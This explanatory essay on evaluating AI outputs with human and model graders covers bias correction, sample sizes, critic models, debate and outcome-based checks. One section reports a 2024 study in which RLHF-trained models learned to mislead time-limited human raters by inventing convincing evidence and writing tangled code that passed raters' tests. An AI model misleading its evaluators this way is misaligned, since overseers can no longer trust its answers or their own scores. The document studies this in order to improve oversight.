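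This works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on biology questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Mistral Large graded their answers.

| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
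| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Grader alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of hit rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate hit rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted average difference, separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the hit rates made the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the problem did not show in the interval. The grader was far better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the sum of the two hit rates minus 1, so random guessing scores 0. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. At the hospital, J is 0.945 + 0.593 − 1, or 0.54.

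Fiedler recommends reporting confidence intervals for each model's J and for the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to share hit rates, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally good, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet shared hit rates still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points. The case study uses small models and multiple-choice questions, so the errors may be smaller elsewhere. But a team can find out whether an old correction fits a new model only by having people score some of the new model's outputs.

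### A limit on what a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a grader no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human scores needed. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Human and grader scores are both pass or fail.
- People score a uniformly random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, and treats the grader as a black box without modelling which questions it finds hard.
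- The grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are right.

The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between human and grader scores. Under these conditions, no unbiased method can make a set of human scores worth more than a set 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large. The last assumption keeps ρ² at or below one half, so that factor is at most two. Roughly speaking, if a model is right 95% of the time and the grader agrees with people 95% of the time, the grader makes as many mistakes as the model. Scoring more outputs with the same grader can't remove this limit.

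The theorem doesn't cover the hospital's grader, because its 85% agreement is higher than the letters' 73% pass rate. But its correlation with Dr Osei still limits how much it can help. With ρ² at 0.36, her 200 scores could never be worth more than about 311 scores without the grader, even if it scored a million letters.

In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one, and the savings were often far smaller. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. The theorem allows larger savings when judging is easier than doing the task. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The theorem also applies to cheap human raters, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model can't replace many expert scores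 either.

### Choosing a sample size

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around and asks how many human scores a study needs. The evaluator first works out n*, the number needed without a grader, and then solves this equation for n:

1/n* = 1/N + (1 − R²) × (1/n − 1/N)

R² is the share of the variation in human scores that the grader can predict, and for pass-or-fail scores it equals ρ². If n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, people need to score 65 outputs when the grader scores 2,000, and about 92 when it scores 400. However many outputs the grader scores, n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

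Going from 200 human scores to 65 cuts the number by about two thirds, which is more than Dorner and colleagues' limit allows. An R² of 0.7 is therefore realistic only when the grader agrees with people more often than the model is right. If half the outputs are good and the grader errs equally often in both directions, an R² of 0.7 requires about 92% agreement.

The table applies Kim's equation to the hospital's 10,000 letters.

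| Margin of error, in points | Without a grader | With the hospital's grader (R² = 0.36) | With a better grader (R² = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | about 300 | about 200 | about 90 |
| ±3 | about 840 | about 560 | about 270 |
| ±2 | about 1,890 | about 1,310 | about 650 |

Comparing two versions of the AI takes more human scoring. If Dr Osei scores 200 letters from each version, and the grader works equally well on both, the difference between the versions' pass rates has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the hospital would often miss an improvement of 3 points.

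Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study. If they overestimate it, they will collect too few human scores, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The equation also treats each human score as correct, so it doesn't account for an expert who is too strict or too lenient.

People can also score a larger share of the kinds of output that the grader judges badly. In one of Kim's examples, the grader scores 500 outputs of a kind it judges well (R² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it judges badly (0.3). To match 200 human scores, people need to score 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. Scoring the same share of both kinds would take about 101, so the reduction is small. Kim finds a reduction of up to 12.9% when the grader's R² differs more between the two kinds.

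### Why doubtful cases are not enough

If Dr Osei reads only letters that the grader failed, the correction can make the estimate worse. In the original sample, she passed 8 of the 40 letters that the grader failed, or 20%. Applying that rate to all 2,000 failed letters would change 400 of them to passes and raise the estimated pass rate from 80% to 84%. The true rate is about 73%, because the grader also passed roughly 1,100 bad letters, which she would never see if she read only the failed ones.

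The hospital can correct for uneven sampling if every letter had some chance of selection and the hospital knows what that chance was. Suppose Dr Osei reads 100 of the 2,000 letters that the grader failed and 100 of the 8,000 that it passed. Each letter she reads from the first group stands for 20 letters, and each from the second stands for 80. If she judges 20 of the first group and 86 of the second to be good, the estimated number of good letters is 20 × 20 + 86 × 80 = 7,280, or about 73%.

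Reading equal numbers from both groups gives a margin of about ±5.6 points even with correct weights, compared with ±5.0 for the simple random sample with the best weighting. The group of letters that the grader passed is four times as large as the other, so its errors affect the total more.

Targeted reading is still useful for finding rare faults. *AI Evals* suggests reading unusually long conversations, repeated attempts and outputs that automated checks have flagged. It also advises including some random outputs in every batch, because a classifier mostly finds the kinds of problems it was built to detect, and complaints miss problems that users don't report. The team should estimate the pass rate from the random outputs alone, or weight the targeted ones to correct for how they were selected.

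### When to score again

| What has changed | What people should score |
|---|---|
| A new model or prompt produces the outputs | A random sample of the new outputs |
| New users or new kinds of request | A random sample that includes enough of the new cases to check them separately |
| The rubric | The old sample again, under the new rubric |
| The grader | Often nothing new, because the new grader can score outputs that people have already scored |
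| Agreement has fallen, or there has been a serious incident | A larger random sample, plus cases that resemble the failure |

If the grader changes, the old human scores are reusable only if nobody used them to tune the new grader.

People also need to score outputs on a schedule, because some changes are unannounced. *AI Evals* recommends reviewing at least 100 new outputs in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. Mature systems may need only a monthly review. These are rules of thumb from consulting work, and 100 outputs may be too few to reveal that a grader is getting worse. If the hospital's grader falls from 85% agreement to 75%, comparing 100 new scores with the original 200 has only about an even chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. With 300 new scores, the chance is about 80%.

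The guide also advises teams to track confidence intervals and investigate if the lower end falls below their threshold. If the hospital requires a pass rate of at least 70%, its estimate of 73% is not yet reassuring, because the interval runs from 68% to 78%. Dr Osei would have to score about 560 letters to narrow the margin from five points to three.

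## Can people score work that they could not have done themselves?

People can score work that they couldn't have done themselves if checking it is easier than doing it. Few people could quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but most can check that 83 × 97 is right. Human scores aren't a sound standard when raters can't tell better work from worse in the time they have. In that case, correcting an automated grader with a sample of human scores also fails, because the correction treats those scores as the truth.

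### Time, knowledge and persuasion

Raters reach this point for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

- They have too little time. A tax professional who could find a missing deadline in ten minutes may overlook it in one.
- They have too little knowledge. A lay reader could study the same letter all day without learning that the deadline exists.
- Something has shaped the outputs to look right. If a developer trains a model on raters' approval, the model learns whatever wins approval, including ways of making a wrong answer convincing.

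To find out which limit it has reached, a team can give some raters several times as long and have an expert score the same outputs. If the extra time brings the raters' scores in line with the expert's, lack of time was the problem. To detect the third limit, the team needs outputs whose correctness it already knows, to count how often raters approve wrong ones before and after training.

### What training for approval did in 2024

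Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did that count in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They then compared each model with its earlier version on 250 questions.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

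Two of the training signals were reward models trained on people's judgements, one on general votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. Instead, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

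| Training signal | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific signal, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

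The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics from studies that the passage never mentioned. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters depended more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of those tests.

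The time limit probably explains much of the raters' trouble with reading. Most people need around 15 minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so in three minutes the raters could read about a fifth of it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model learns to exploit hurried readers, but it is weaker evidence about readers who have time to check.

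Both models had about seven billion parameters and are now very old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. More recent evidence also shows that raters miss important things, although it doesn't isolate the effect of training. In a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters often failed to notice when GPT-5.6 endorsed a distressed person's account of events.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead on its own. Rewarding models for actual correctness during training worked better. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The improvement also rules out the explanation that the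 models had reached the limit of their ability.

### Models that criticise the work

If raters miss faults, another model can point them out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique other models' answers. Each critique quotes parts of the answer and explains what is wrong with them.

To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug themselves, they could tell whether a critique had found it, even if they would have missed it in someone else's code. Planting errors is also a good way to test raters, because it gives them known faults to find in work that is otherwise too hard to check completely.

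The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to people making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a Python library, and to the difficulty of the bugs. Giving these reviewers more time might therefore not have been enough to match CriticGPT.

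A third group of reviews came from people who started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

| Who reviewed the code | Coverage of serious faults | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | More than people or teams |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People with help found more real faults than people without it, but they also made more false complaints. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well they can check the critic's complaints. Suppose Dr Osei scores 100 letters, 20 of which have a serious fault. A critic correctly flags 16 of the faulty letters but also flags 24 good ones.

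| How the letters are scored | Faulty letters passed | Good letters failed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei alone | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Dr Osei accepts every complaint | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Dr Osei checks every complaint | 5 | 2 | 7 |

In this invented example, the same critic either more than doubles her mistakes or cuts them by almost half. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system did mislead people in the experiment with invented criminal cases. A critic is most useful when it points to something the rater can verify quickly, such as a line of code that crashes when run.

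OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rescored "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a critique may persuade people as well as inform them. But the result suggests that a sizeable number of "flawless" labels were wrong.

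McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases and add new ones. Their evaluation used mostly short pieces of code and included no bugs spread across many files. Later projects have used models more cautiously. In the 2026 comparison that sent disputed ratings back to clinicians, for example, the clinicians scored first and made the final decisions.

### Smaller parts, opposing arguments and more time

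Dividing work into parts, as PaperBench's rubrics do, lets raters check something too large to judge at once. This mainly helps when raters lack time. It helps when they lack expertise only if the parts require less of it than the whole, as when a non-specialist checks that a quotation appears in the cited source. The method is weakest at catching faults in how the parts fit together.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each model will expose the other's false claims, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The judges couldn't read the passage, but the debaters could quote it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the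 time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. When language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%.

Wen's raters, who heard only one side, did much worse than Khan's, but the models, questions and time limits also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap was due to the opposing argument. Reading tests also suit debate unusually well, because a single passage contains the answer and a genuine quotation can settle many disputes. McAleese and colleagues call these tests a toy setting. Two models arguing about a research plan would have no such passage to quote, and might both overlook the same flaw.

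Giving raters more time is the simplest remedy, and it works when they already have the knowledge they need. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, the raters who took longest found the most errors, though they were also the most skilled. More time isn't always enough, as OpenAI's code reviewers spent 50 minutes and still missed bugs that a model found. A team should first try extra time on a small batch and, if the verdicts don't change, pay for different raters instead.

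### Outcomes in place of opinions

Sometimes an evaluator can wait to see whether the work was right, or use old cases with known answers. Microsoft used old cases in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

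Physicians who solve 36% of the cases would be poor judges of the system's answers if they had only their own opinions to rely on. They can score an answer easily when they see the known diagnosis beside it, though a few cases still need judgement, such as whether "heart failure" is close enough when the recorded diagnosis is a rare disease that causes it.

Checking an answer against the known diagnosis tests only part of a doctor's work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation assessed requests for evidence and estimated the cost of tests, but did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study. Old cases also leave out patients whose illness nobody identified, and published answers may end up in a model's training data.

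New outcomes avoid that last problem but take longer to collect. The invented hospital could check whether patients got the blood tests mentioned in their letters. Suppose 10% of patients miss the test with the old letters and 7% with the new ones. The hospital would need about 1,350 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to wait until the deadline for every test had passed, whereas Dr Osei could notice an unclear sentence the same afternoon.

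Individual outcomes can also mislead. A careful family doctor may arrange the test despite a bad letter, and a patient may miss the test even when the letter is good. If a test is never done because the letter wrongly left it out, nobody learns what it would have shown.

Laboratory work has similar problems. An experiment could show whether a model's instructions for modifying a petunia work, which would be stronger evidence than an expert's opinion that they look feasible. But the experiment might fail because of a contaminated sample, and success wouldn't rule out a better method. It makes sense for a team to use experts for most outputs and check a random sample of their verdicts against outcomes. If the outputs that experts pass do no better than those they fail, the experts' scores aren't measuring what the team needs.

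### Scoring without an answer key

Comparing raters can reveal mistakes even when no outcome is available. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 letters, and every letter has one correct verdict. If they disagree on 30 letters, exactly one of them is wrong about each of those, so together they have made at least 30 mistakes, and at least one grader has made 15 or more. If the hospital requires each grader to be right on at least 90 letters, it knows that at least one of them has fallen short, but not which.

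Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of reasoning to build "no-knowledge alarms," which need only counts of the graders' verdicts. If one grader passes 90 of the 100 letters and the other passes 60, they must disagree on at least 30. The same reasoning applies to human experts. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so if every case had a right answer, their average error rate was at least 11%. If both raters were wrong but agreed on every case, no alarm would go off.

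Two people's lists of errors can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose Dr Osei finds 12 errors in a long report and a second doctor, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second doctor caught half of Dr Osei's errors, so if Dr Osei's list is typical, the second doctor's 10 errors are about half of the report's total. The report then has about 20 errors, and since the doctors found 16 between them, they missed about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, which is likely when neither doctor could have done the work.

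Comparing model graders with one another can save experts time but can't replace them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five model graders to assess two small models that coach dental hygiene students. The checks showed that some answers had been cut off, and that one grader kept flagging made-up facts that no other grader saw. One coach scored higher in 29 of the 35 combinations of grader and quality measured, but the researchers did not think this was enough to declare a winner. No dental hygiene expert had scored the answers. DeShong and colleagues present the method only as a way to decide which candidates an expert should assess.

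### When the work takes a person several days

These difficulties grow as models take on longer tasks. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These tasks have answers that can be checked, so nobody has to read through all the work to score it, but people still have to attempt the tasks to show how long they take.

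Having people attempt the tasks is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Sometimes no human attempt succeeds, and METR has to estimate the completion time another way.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. The estimated time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore more reliable for estimating how fast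 models are improving than for determining which tasks a model can do today.

Tasks with checkable answers may also overstate general progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. METR has added some of these harder-to-verify tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so using a model to grade the hardest work would not yet solve the problem.

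McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. That fairly described OpenAI's contractors, but specialists can still find serious faults in work they know well. Epoch's staff did so in October 2026, and METR's staff could judge the proposed evaluations because their job is designing evaluations. If a model proposed a research direction that none of them had considered, their scores would be closer to forecasts, and it might take months or years to find out whether the scores were right.
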